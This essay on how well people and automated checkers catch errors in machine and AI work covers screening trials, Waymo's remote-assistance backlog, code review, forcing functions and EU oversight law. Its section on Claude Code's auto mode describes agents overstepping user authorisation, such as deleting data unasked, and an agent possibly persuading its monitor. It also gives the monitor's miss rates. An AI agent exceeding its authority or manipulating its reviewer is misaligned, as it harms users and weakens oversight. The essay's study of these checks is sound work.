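Suppose the parts are for gas boilers, and the software's errors can cause a leak while the clerk's errors usually just lead to a return. As in the earlier comparison of pilots and doctors, we multiply each term of the formula by the harm done by each error it counts. With the better software, the check is worth having if the errors the clerk corrects are at least 4.6 times as harmful as the ones the clerk introduces. With the weaker software, the check does more harm than good if the errors the clerk introduces are over 12% more harmful than the ones the clerk corrects.

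The value of a clerk's check depends on how harmful the errors the clerk actually corrects would have been. If the clerk spots a door handle of the wrong colour but misses the wrong gas valve, the check is not justified, however dangerous a wrong valve would be.

Sheridan and Parasuraman's *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (2000) gives a method for choosing whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The choice depends on how often each one misses a failure or raises a false alarm, how serious those errors are, and how often failures occur. The method treats the person and the machine as alternatives, whereas a human checker works on what the machine has already produced.

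This makes it risky to estimate *c* from how well a person does the task alone. A clerk who chooses the right part 90% of the time may catch fewer than 90% of the software's errors, because both may fail on the same orders. If a worn label makes an 8 look like a 3, the clerk may misread it too and approve the wrong part. Seeing the software's reading first can also lead the clerk to read the label the same way.

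In the worked example, if shared errors reduce *c* from 40% to 30%, the gain with the weaker software becomes a loss of 22.5 orders in 10,000. A checker who makes more mistakes, but on different orders from the software, may therefore be more useful than a more accurate one.

### What experiments with people and AI show

The formula implies that a person is more likely to improve on a weak machine than on a strong one. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found this pattern by combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than AI at the task, but worse than AI alone when AI was better.

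On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). This is a demanding comparison, because an organisation may not know in advance whether its people or its AI will do better. It also exaggerates the loss somewhat, because when the two scores are close, the higher one is often partly due to luck.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But they did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because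 few experiments tested the AI by itself.

The 2026 analysis also found that people improved most with AI when the AI alone was better than they were. This is compatible with the 2024 result, which used a different comparison. Suppose an AI system answers 95% of questions correctly, a person answers 80%, and together they answer 90%. Their joint score is ten points higher than the person's alone but five points lower than the AI's alone.

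These averages are a poor guide to any particular job because results varied enormously between experiments. The researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated analysis, so some extraction errors may remain. The experiments generally measured performance while the AI was working, but a person may be valuable for coping when it fails.

Combinations of people and AI performed better when each handled different parts of a task than when they did not divide the work. This suggests that dividing the work helps, but the analysis was exploratory and the experiments may have differed in other ways. Breast screening is a good example of such a division.

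### The Swedish breast-screening trial

In Sweden's screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

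Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their main measure was interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. The detection rates in the table come from an earlier analysis of the trial, summarised in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

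| Outcome | With AI support | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the result rules out, with reasonable confidence, that AI support increased them by 20% or more.

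Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) occurred per 1,000. So most of the extra cancers would not have come to light before the next screening. Finding them early may have made treatment easier, or some might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* favours the first possibility, because most were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes.

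MASAI's success is consistent with the meta-analyses, because the trial compared radiologists using AI with radiologists alone, and combinations usually do well in that comparison. The trial did not test AI alone, so it cannot show whether the radiologists improved on the AI's results or made them worse.

The AI in the trial also directed the second reader to the images most likely to show cancer, whereas an ordinary approval step would have a radiologist approve a verdict on each image. The spare-parts example shows why this can help. Suppose the better software, which is wrong on 1% of orders, can pick out the tenth it is least sure of, and these contain 60% of its errors. It is then wrong on 6% of those orders. By checking only them, the same clerk would add about five correct orders per 10,000 instead of losing 116, and would do a tenth of the work. The comparison is loose because a radiologist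 still read every image in MASAI.

The AI and the radiologists also seem to miss partly different cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* applied the software version from MASAI to older Norwegian mammograms. It gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found and 45.0% of the interval cancers. The software did much worse on the cancers that people had missed, although some of these may not yet have been visible. It still flagged nearly half of them, so a second look might have caught some.

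Another way to combine human and AI judgment is to hide the AI's opinion until people have given theirs. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, so it couldn't influence their first reading. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than the usual two readers alone.

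A much larger trial, launched in England in November 2026, will include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### Why a small rise in requests can cause long delays

The accuracy formula leaves out waiting time. A case that needs a person's approval waits until someone is free, and a small increase in requests can make that wait much longer.

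Suppose one checker can answer 60 requests an hour. Under the usual simple assumptions of queueing theory, in which requests arrive at random and some take longer than others, the average time from a request to its answer is

hours until answered = 1 ÷ (requests the checker can answer per hour − requests arriving per hour)

| Requests arriving per hour | Share of time the checker is busy | Average time until answered |
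|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 48 | 80% | 5 minutes |
| 54 | 90% | 10 minutes |
| 57 | 95% | 20 minutes |
| 59 | 98% | 1 hour |

Going from 54 requests an hour to 57, an increase of less than 6%, doubles the time a request takes to get through the check. The checker needs idle minutes to catch up when several requests arrive together. A manager who sees those minutes as waste and fills them with more work takes away the checker's chance to catch up.

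Above 60 requests an hour, the backlog keeps growing for as long as the surge lasts. A large team with a shared queue can work closer to its capacity without long waits, but if requests exceed that capacity by 20%, a request that arrives an hour into the surge will still wait 12 minutes. The backlog also outlasts the surge, because the team can only clear it once requests fall below capacity.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

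Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, ran into this problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go and waits for the answer.

In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) says that some traffic lights were out from noon without causing its cars notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation began to far exceed the usual number, and some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

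Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. The cars eventually drove on by themselves after more than 96% of these stops. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so we can't tell how many were due to the queue for assistants.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. So a second queue had formed, of people trying to get the stuck cars moved. Reports of problem cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, which is consistent with a backlog outlasting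 the surge that caused it.

Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation created a backlog. The company had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its service and was now adapting them to its current scale. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the episode was an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

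Waymo's staffing shows how such a system can work well on most days. The company's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If every car were on the road and needed one minute of help an hour, the assistants would be busy 71% of the time. If each car needed a minute and a half, there would be more work than they could do. This level of staffing is fine as long as cars need help at different times and for different reasons, but a power cut makes many need it at once. Stuck cars may then add to the traffic that holds up others.

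Waymo has responded mainly by reducing how often its cars request confirmation at traffic lights that have lost power. It now notifies the cars when an area has an outage, and a sudden rise in requests triggers an internal alert. In effect, the company has decided that many of these confirmations were not worth the delay.

That may be right, but outsiders cannot check it because they don't know how often assistants stopped a car from making a mistake, or how often they held up a car that could safely have gone. Seven self-driving companies, including Waymo, answered a US senator's questions about remote assistance, but none disclosed how often assistants intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

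### Code review when AI writes the code

An AI tool that produces more work every month can create a permanent surge in work for people to check, unlike a power cut, which ends. In software companies, this work often arrives as pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a company that decided in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the average had risen from 21.2 a month to 44.3. The researchers estimate that AI raised the number to between 1.5 and 2.09 times its earlier level. The range is wide because part of the rise happened across all the developers at once, so its cause is unclear.

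The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

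People reviewed at least as much code in total as before. There were so many more pull requests that the number with a written human comment probably rose by about two-thirds, but the number with no human review at all rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and handled most of the extra load by approving twice as many without comment. An approval without comment leaves no evidence that the reviewer read the code, though it doesn't prove carelessness, since good code may need no comment.

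Pull requests that got a commented human review also took longer to finish. Before the surge, 90% of them were finished within about 63 hours. That time rose to a peak of about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall delays fell, but only because more code skipped this kind of review.

So far, losing these human reviews seems to have done the company little harm. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the lost reviews had rarely caught important problems, or the AI reviewers caught them instead. But He and colleagues warn that these measures can miss defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. Their evidence makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely but cannot rule out slower damage.

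This was one company, with generous AI budgets and a public target. A wider study, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed a steady share, about 80%, of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI. This gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it.

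The lowest rate of human review, under 30%, was among developers the study calls "fleet operators", who presumably run many AI agents. But people had reviewed only about half of these developers' work in early 2024, before agents were in use, so AI does not explain the whole difference.

Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that developers are turning to AI reviewers because they already have too much to review. In the paper's survey, 89% of developers checked whether the AI's comments on the code they reviewed were valid, which gave them another task. A quarter used AI to decide which changes within a pull request deserved their attention, and 13% used it to choose between pull requests.

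This resembles the way MASAI directed its second readers, and it could make good use of scarce reviewers. But the Swedish researchers could count the cancers that emerged after a clear mammogram. A software company that lets AI choose which code people review needs a similar measure, such as a careful human review of a random sample of the code the AI passed over.

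## What makes people better at checking and taking over?

People often miss errors in a machine's work that they would have avoided by doing the task themselves. Most remedies therefore give people back some of the automated work, for example by making them answer before the machine does. Another is to have them check fewer things. Researchers have tested several of these remedies on people who take advice from AI, but few on people who oversee AI agents.

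### Asking for the person's own answer first

Suppose an insurance assessor estimates a roof repair at £4,000 and then sees the software's estimate of £9,000. The gap is a reason to look at the photographs again. An assessor who sees £9,000 first may find damage in the same photographs to justify it.

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three with 199 people online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In the forcing designs, people either answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to see it. In two simpler designs, the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately.

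| Answers that named the right ingredient | No AI | AI, simpler designs | AI, forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers on questions where the AI was wrong, though people with no AI still did much better on those questions. The overall share of right answers hardly changed. The AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, so people in the forcing designs must have lost on those questions most of what they gained on the others.

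The three forcing designs did not differ reliably, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting half a minute. People also tended to like and trust a design less if they did well with it when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses software by user ratings might therefore reject the safer design.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people to read witness statements and rate the probability that a defendant was guilty as high, medium or low. Some gave their rating before seeing the AI's assessment and others gave it afterwards. When the AI's assessment was wrong, 66% of those who judged first were right, compared with 37% of those who judged afterwards.

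But the people who had judged first then saw the AI's wrong assessment and could confirm or change their own. Only 43% gave the right answer at this step, not reliably more than the 34% in the other group. Only 10 of the 74 accepted the AI's view outright, but 32 chose "medium". The wrong advice had mostly made them unsure. A larger experiment with clearer cases had a similar result.

An organisation that asks people for a first answer should therefore record it along with the final decision, because the first answer is the more accurate of the two. Agudo and colleagues suggest that people should decide first, the AI should give a second opinion, and someone else should settle any disagreement. That takes another person's time whenever the two disagree, even when the AI is right.

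If the AI is usually right, answering before seeing its analysis may not help. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 doctors diagnose written cases. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, those who gave their own first scored 82%, and those without AI scored 75%. The three-point difference between the AI groups could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did reliably better. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so doctors had little to gain by resisting its influence.

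The trial also found that doctors' answers can influence the AI's. The AI was supposed to analyse each case independently, but when doctors answered first, it received their answers along with the case. In a sample of such cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A second opinion is much less useful if it copies the first, so the AI should write its analysis before it receives the doctor's.

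Other tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs did not reduce the AI's influence. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people had to write their own response before they saw the AI's. This did not offset the harm from the AI's errors. People found the requirement too much effort, and they relied on the AI more once they no longer had to write first.

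For AI agents, answering first is so far mainly a proposal, which Mitchell and colleagues include in their list of remedies. A developer who wrote a whole program before seeing the agent's version would lose the benefit of the agent. Asking people questions about the agent's plan takes less work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, some had to say what would happen if a key step failed, some did both, and some did neither.

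In the raw figures, people who identified an assumption gave the most accurate reviews, but their lead over people who answered no question could be due to chance. In a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, the assumption question instead made reviews significantly less accurate. The model also reverses the order of all four groups and, contrary to the raw figures, makes plans with errors look easier to judge than plans without them. The researchers may therefore have swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. If so, the model supports the assumption question, but we can't tell from the study as published whether the question helps.

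### Explanations

An explanation can make a machine's wrong answer more convincing, although designers hope it will expose bad reasoning. In the meal experiment, the people who did worst when the AI was wrong had been shown an explanation. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people rarely work through each explanation and instead take its presence as a sign that the AI is competent.

Explanations help more if they make an answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. If an AI agent concludes that a customer is owed a refund, a link to the relevant sentence of the contract lets a clerk check this in ten seconds. Three paragraphs of argument may take longer to check than the contract takes to read, so the clerk may accept them just because they sound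 sensible.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on a working AI agent that uses a web browser. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the users noticed. The agent displayed every step it took, but the list was so long that people struggled to find what mattered.

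The researchers then gave 12 people three kinds of summary. People spotted 39% of the agent's wrong answers with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so some may have been easier. But people who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, which may explain why the flowchart did worst. For example, visiting the aquarium's website is a sensible step, and only a list of assumptions would show that the agent had guessed a price.

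The checklist also took the longest, at almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others. In a final study, 12 people used an improved version and found errors faster than with the original display. They were not meaningfully more accurate, though, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. Still, an interface that makes people faster and more confident but no more accurate could lead a company to trust its checks too much.

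### Planted errors

Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags and then tells screeners whether they spotted them. This measures screeners' performance and also lets them see threats more often, which matters because people are more likely to miss rare targets. In 2007, Wolfe's group found that short periods of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets later, when targets were rare and feedback was poor.

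The same method could work for approval prompts. Suppose one in every thousand of an agent's commands is dangerous, and a company adds one harmless command that looks dangerous for every fifty real ones. Users would then see about 21 dangerous-looking commands in every thousand instead of one, and would learn immediately whether they had caught each fake.

The drawback is that users spend time on 20 fakes for each real danger. They may also become more suspicious and refuse more harmless commands. The company has to make sure that a fake can never run. Mitchell and colleagues warn that the company could reuse the results to judge employees' performance. People might then concentrate on passing the tests, for example by learning what the fakes look like.

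Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors in the work of AI agents and giving people who miss one a break, a different task or retraining. In an experiment with paid testers, Anthropic planted a dangerous command to measure how well people check, but did not test whether repeated planting makes them better at it. For research done by AI, Gan and Gan suggest adding a mistake, such as a reversed sign or an unsuitable statistical test, to an analysis that people have already verified. They also note that researchers who test safeguards against harmful AI already create simulated attacks, which could serve as planted errors for human auditors.

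### Handing the task back

An automated system can also temporarily return a task to its operator. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, using a flight simulation like the one in the 1993 experiment, in which an automated routine monitored the engines. Halfway through the second of three half-hour sessions, some participants had to monitor the engines themselves for ten minutes before the routine took over again.

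In the first 40 minutes, all the groups were poor at noticing when the automated routine failed. After ten minutes of doing the task manually, people noticed significantly more failures than those who had kept the automation throughout. This was true whether everyone got the task back or only those who had been monitoring poorly did.

Ten minutes of manual work does little harm in a simulator, but in real work people will probably do the task less well than the machine during that time, and each handover could cause confusion about who is in charge. The experiment also lasted less than two hours, so it shows that manual work can restore attention but not that it preserves skills over years.

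It may also matter whether people see the manual work as part of the job or as an obstacle. People who had to write their own response before seeing the AI's relied on the AI more once the requirement ended, whereas the simulator's operators monitored the automation better. Perhaps watching the engines taught the operators what to look for, while writing a response mainly taught people how much effort the AI could save them.

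Mitchell and colleagues propose that people who oversee AI agents regularly do the work themselves, without AI, but they do not test this proposal. For example, a developer might fix one fault a week by hand in code that an agent normally maintains.

### Training, breaks and rotation

Training people about automation's errors can help them avoid some mistakes but not others. In Skitka's simulated cockpit, trained students followed fewer of the aid's wrong instructions than untrained students did, but missed just as many unannounced events. People who have learned to distrust the aid's instructions have a reason to check when one appears, but nothing prompts them to look when the aid gives no alert.

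Breaks could relieve tiredness, but Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even before they had time to get tired. Breaks would therefore leave most of the problem unsolved for people who approve commands.

Rotation moves people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it. Its main drawback is that someone who takes over supervising an agent halfway through a job doesn't know what the agent has already done. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation and training for people who oversee agents, but they offer these as proposals rather than results.

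### Letting an automated reviewer approve most actions

All of these remedies require more effort from people, while Claude Code's auto mode requires less because a language model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic says the agent can read files and edit those inside the user's project without review, because such edits are easy to inspect afterwards. Other actions, such as shell commands and requests to websites, go to the reviewer unless they are narrow kinds of command that the user has allowed in advance.

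The reviewer sees what the user wrote and what the agent is trying to do, but not the agent's comments or the results of its earlier actions. Anthropic hides the comments so the agent can't talk the reviewer into approving something. When Anthropic included the comments and results, the reviewer was worse at catching actions that went too far. Explanations can apparently mislead automated checkers as they can human ones.

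A quick first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass reconsiders only what the first flagged. The reviewer is supposed to block actions that destroy data or send it outside the organisation, weaken security, use passwords or keys the user did not provide for the task, or skip required checks. It treats anything the agent chose to do as unauthorised unless the user asked for it. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" (old working versions of the code) does not authorise the agent to delete the versions colleagues share on a server.

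In an early test, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but mistaken something the user said for permission.

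When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve commands. This is sensible because the agent keeps attempting things that look dangerous, but the user may by then know little about the session. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default.

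Adding a person behind the reviewer would not help much if that person approves nearly everything. In Anthropic's experiment, the reviewer let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers had refused only six of those 116.

People might do better if they saw only what the reviewer had flagged. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 commands, ten of them dangerous, and the reviewer performs as it did in the early test. It would flag about eight dangerous commands and 40 harmless ones, so about one in six of the commands a person checked would be dangerous, instead of one in a thousand. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, had started building something similar before auto mode existed. According to Vorwerck, a small model approved the routine 90% of actions, and the rest went to a person.

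### Does auto mode prevent harm in real use?

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only sessions from users who had agreed to the use of their data. An AI model rated how much harm the agent had done in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious unintended harm, such as deleting rows from a live database without an explicit request, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

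These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 1,000 sessions, and five in each mode caused serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 80 of the manual sessions and 210 of the auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though both modes were equally safe. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

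The grading could also be biased. If the model that graded the sessions tended to miss the same kinds of harm as the automated reviewer, it would overlook harms that the reviewer had let through. People could help test this by regrading a sample of sessions without knowing which mode each one used.

Anthropic also didn't assign the modes at random. Users chose them, and some avoid auto mode for their riskiest work. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he switches to checking each action by hand when a session can change live systems. If many users do the same, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious harm, and will look worse even if manual approval is just as safe. The article features satisfied customers, so we can't tell from it how common this is.

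The session data are therefore weak evidence that auto mode prevents harm. The experiment with testers is better evidence that the reviewer recognises dangerous commands, because the reviewer and the testers judged the same commands. Randomly assigning similar tasks to the two modes could show whether auto mode reduces harm.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems a business depends on. This advice makes sense if the review is careful. A user who approves five important changes a week has time to spend ten minutes on each, unlike one who gets hundreds of prompts a day, but may still not read them carefully.

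### Loosening review in stages

An organisation can also start with strict review and relax it as evidence builds up. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400 patients, doctors review prescriptions after they are issued, and then they check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

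For the first 100 patients, the doctor is checking the AI and can stop a bad prescription. After that, the doctor is backing it up, because a patient may already be using the cream when the doctor finds a mistake. This is easier to accept for acne creams than for drugs that can do lasting damage within a day.

Checking 100 cases can reveal frequent errors but not rare ones. A system that makes a mistake in 3% of cases has about a 5% chance of getting 100 right in a row, so if doctors found no errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 cases without an error, the limit would be about 0.6%. Both limits double if doctors recognise only half of the errors they see. Even after 500 cases without an error, doctors would know little about how the system performs on a kind of patient who rarely appears among them.

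Weekly samples are mainly useful for noticing that a system has become worse. If doctors check 25 prescriptions a week and the error rate rises to 2%, they will see one error every two weeks on average, and it could take them months to tell this apart from bad luck. An update to the AI model would be a good reason to return to stricter review for a while, because the earlier results could be a poor guide to the new version.

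### Matching the remedy to the job

The best way to check an AI's work depends on how long a person would need to reach an answer alone. Having people record their own answer before seeing the machine's suits short, important judgements, such as an insurance estimate or a reading of a scan, provided that the machine is wrong often enough to justify the effort and the organisation keeps both answers. When an agent has done hours of work, checking a list of its assumptions is more practical, although there is little evidence for this method. For large numbers of routine commands, an automated reviewer is a better choice than a person. Before an organisation pays people to check anything, it could plant some errors to find out how many they catch.

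People who carry out an AI's recommendation have less room to use these remedies. Pilots who hear a collision warning have no time to form their own answer, so they need enough practice to respond quickly and fully. An administrator who types in an agent's database command usually does have time, and could write down how many records the command should delete, then run a version that only counts them. If the administrator expects 300 and the count is 40,000, either the agent or the typing is wrong. This small version of answering first is untested, but it takes about a minute.

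People who back up a machine need to practise the task more than they need prompts. Handing the task back to them has the best experimental support for keeping them attentive, and an organisation can schedule this for a time when mistakes would do little harm. Practice matters more when an automated reviewer takes over the approvals, because users then see less of what the agent does. The reviewer also frees time for practice. A developer who answers two prompts a day instead of 200, at ten seconds each, saves almost three hours a week, which may be enough to rehearse restoring the database from a backup with the agent switched off.

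## What do laws expect of the human, and who is blamed when the check fails?

Some organisations keep a person in the process because the law requires it. Two such laws in the European Union are the AI Act of 2024 and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016. Both impose duties on organisations, but neither states how many errors a human checker must catch.

### What the AI Act requires

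The AI Act's rules on human oversight apply to high-risk AI systems. Some of these serve purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as choosing between job applicants or assessing whether someone can repay a loan. Others are part of products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the rule that includes the 2026 amendments, requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The provider, usually the developer, must build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to put in place, or do both. The table applies the rule to software that ranks job applicants.

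| What overseers must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it goes wrong | Know that it handles foreign qualifications badly |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that a high rank can make a weak application look strong |
| Interpret its output correctly | Know that a score of 80 does not mean an 80% chance of doing the job well |
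| Disregard or reverse its output | Interview someone it ranked last |
| Intervene or stop it safely | Halt the ranking when it starts rejecting everyone from one college |

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act names, but being aware of it is weak protection. The students in Skitka's simulated cockpit knew that their aid could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong instructions. The deployer, not the provider, controls how many applications a recruiter has to review in an hour. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must also assign the checking to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act places these duties on providers and deployers, not on the employee who does the checking.

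The rule is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law may exempt police and border authorities. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 60% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm 36%, but the figure could be close to 60% if the same lookalikes fool them both.

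Regulators will find it hard to tell whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is no clear standard for judging this, or for judging whether overseers recognise automation bias. A company could easily document that its staff had attended a course and had a stop button. Planting errors in the AI's output to see whether staff catch them would reveal more, but someone would still have to decide how many they need to catch.

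### When the rules start to apply

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for AI used for the purposes listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers said the technical standards and national authorities were late.

Systems on the market before the relevant date will come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. This exemption also covers new copies of the same model. An employer could therefore keep using recruitment software from 2026, and the software would never have to comply if it stayed unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they haven't changed.

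### When a credit score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation might hope to avoid this rule by having an employee confirm whatever the software recommends.

The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22, according to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023).

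A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data it held on her and asked it to delete some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

The Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer's loan application when the score is too low. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring method, and the lender generally couldn't because it didn't know the details.

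By this reasoning, a low score is more than advice even when a bank employee turns it into a refusal letter. The employee is much like an administrator who types in an AI agent's command because the company expects it. Article 22 prohibits such a score unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The Court left it to the German court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scores.

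The ruling may matter well beyond credit. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that the city's data protection commissioner compared credit agencies to AI systems that do preparatory work for decisions.

The Court did not say how much reliance counts as "strongly". A high refusal rate after low scores is some evidence of strong reliance, but a careful lender might have refused many of the same applicants anyway. A bank could test this by giving its staff invented applications with randomly chosen scores and seeing how often the score changes their decision.

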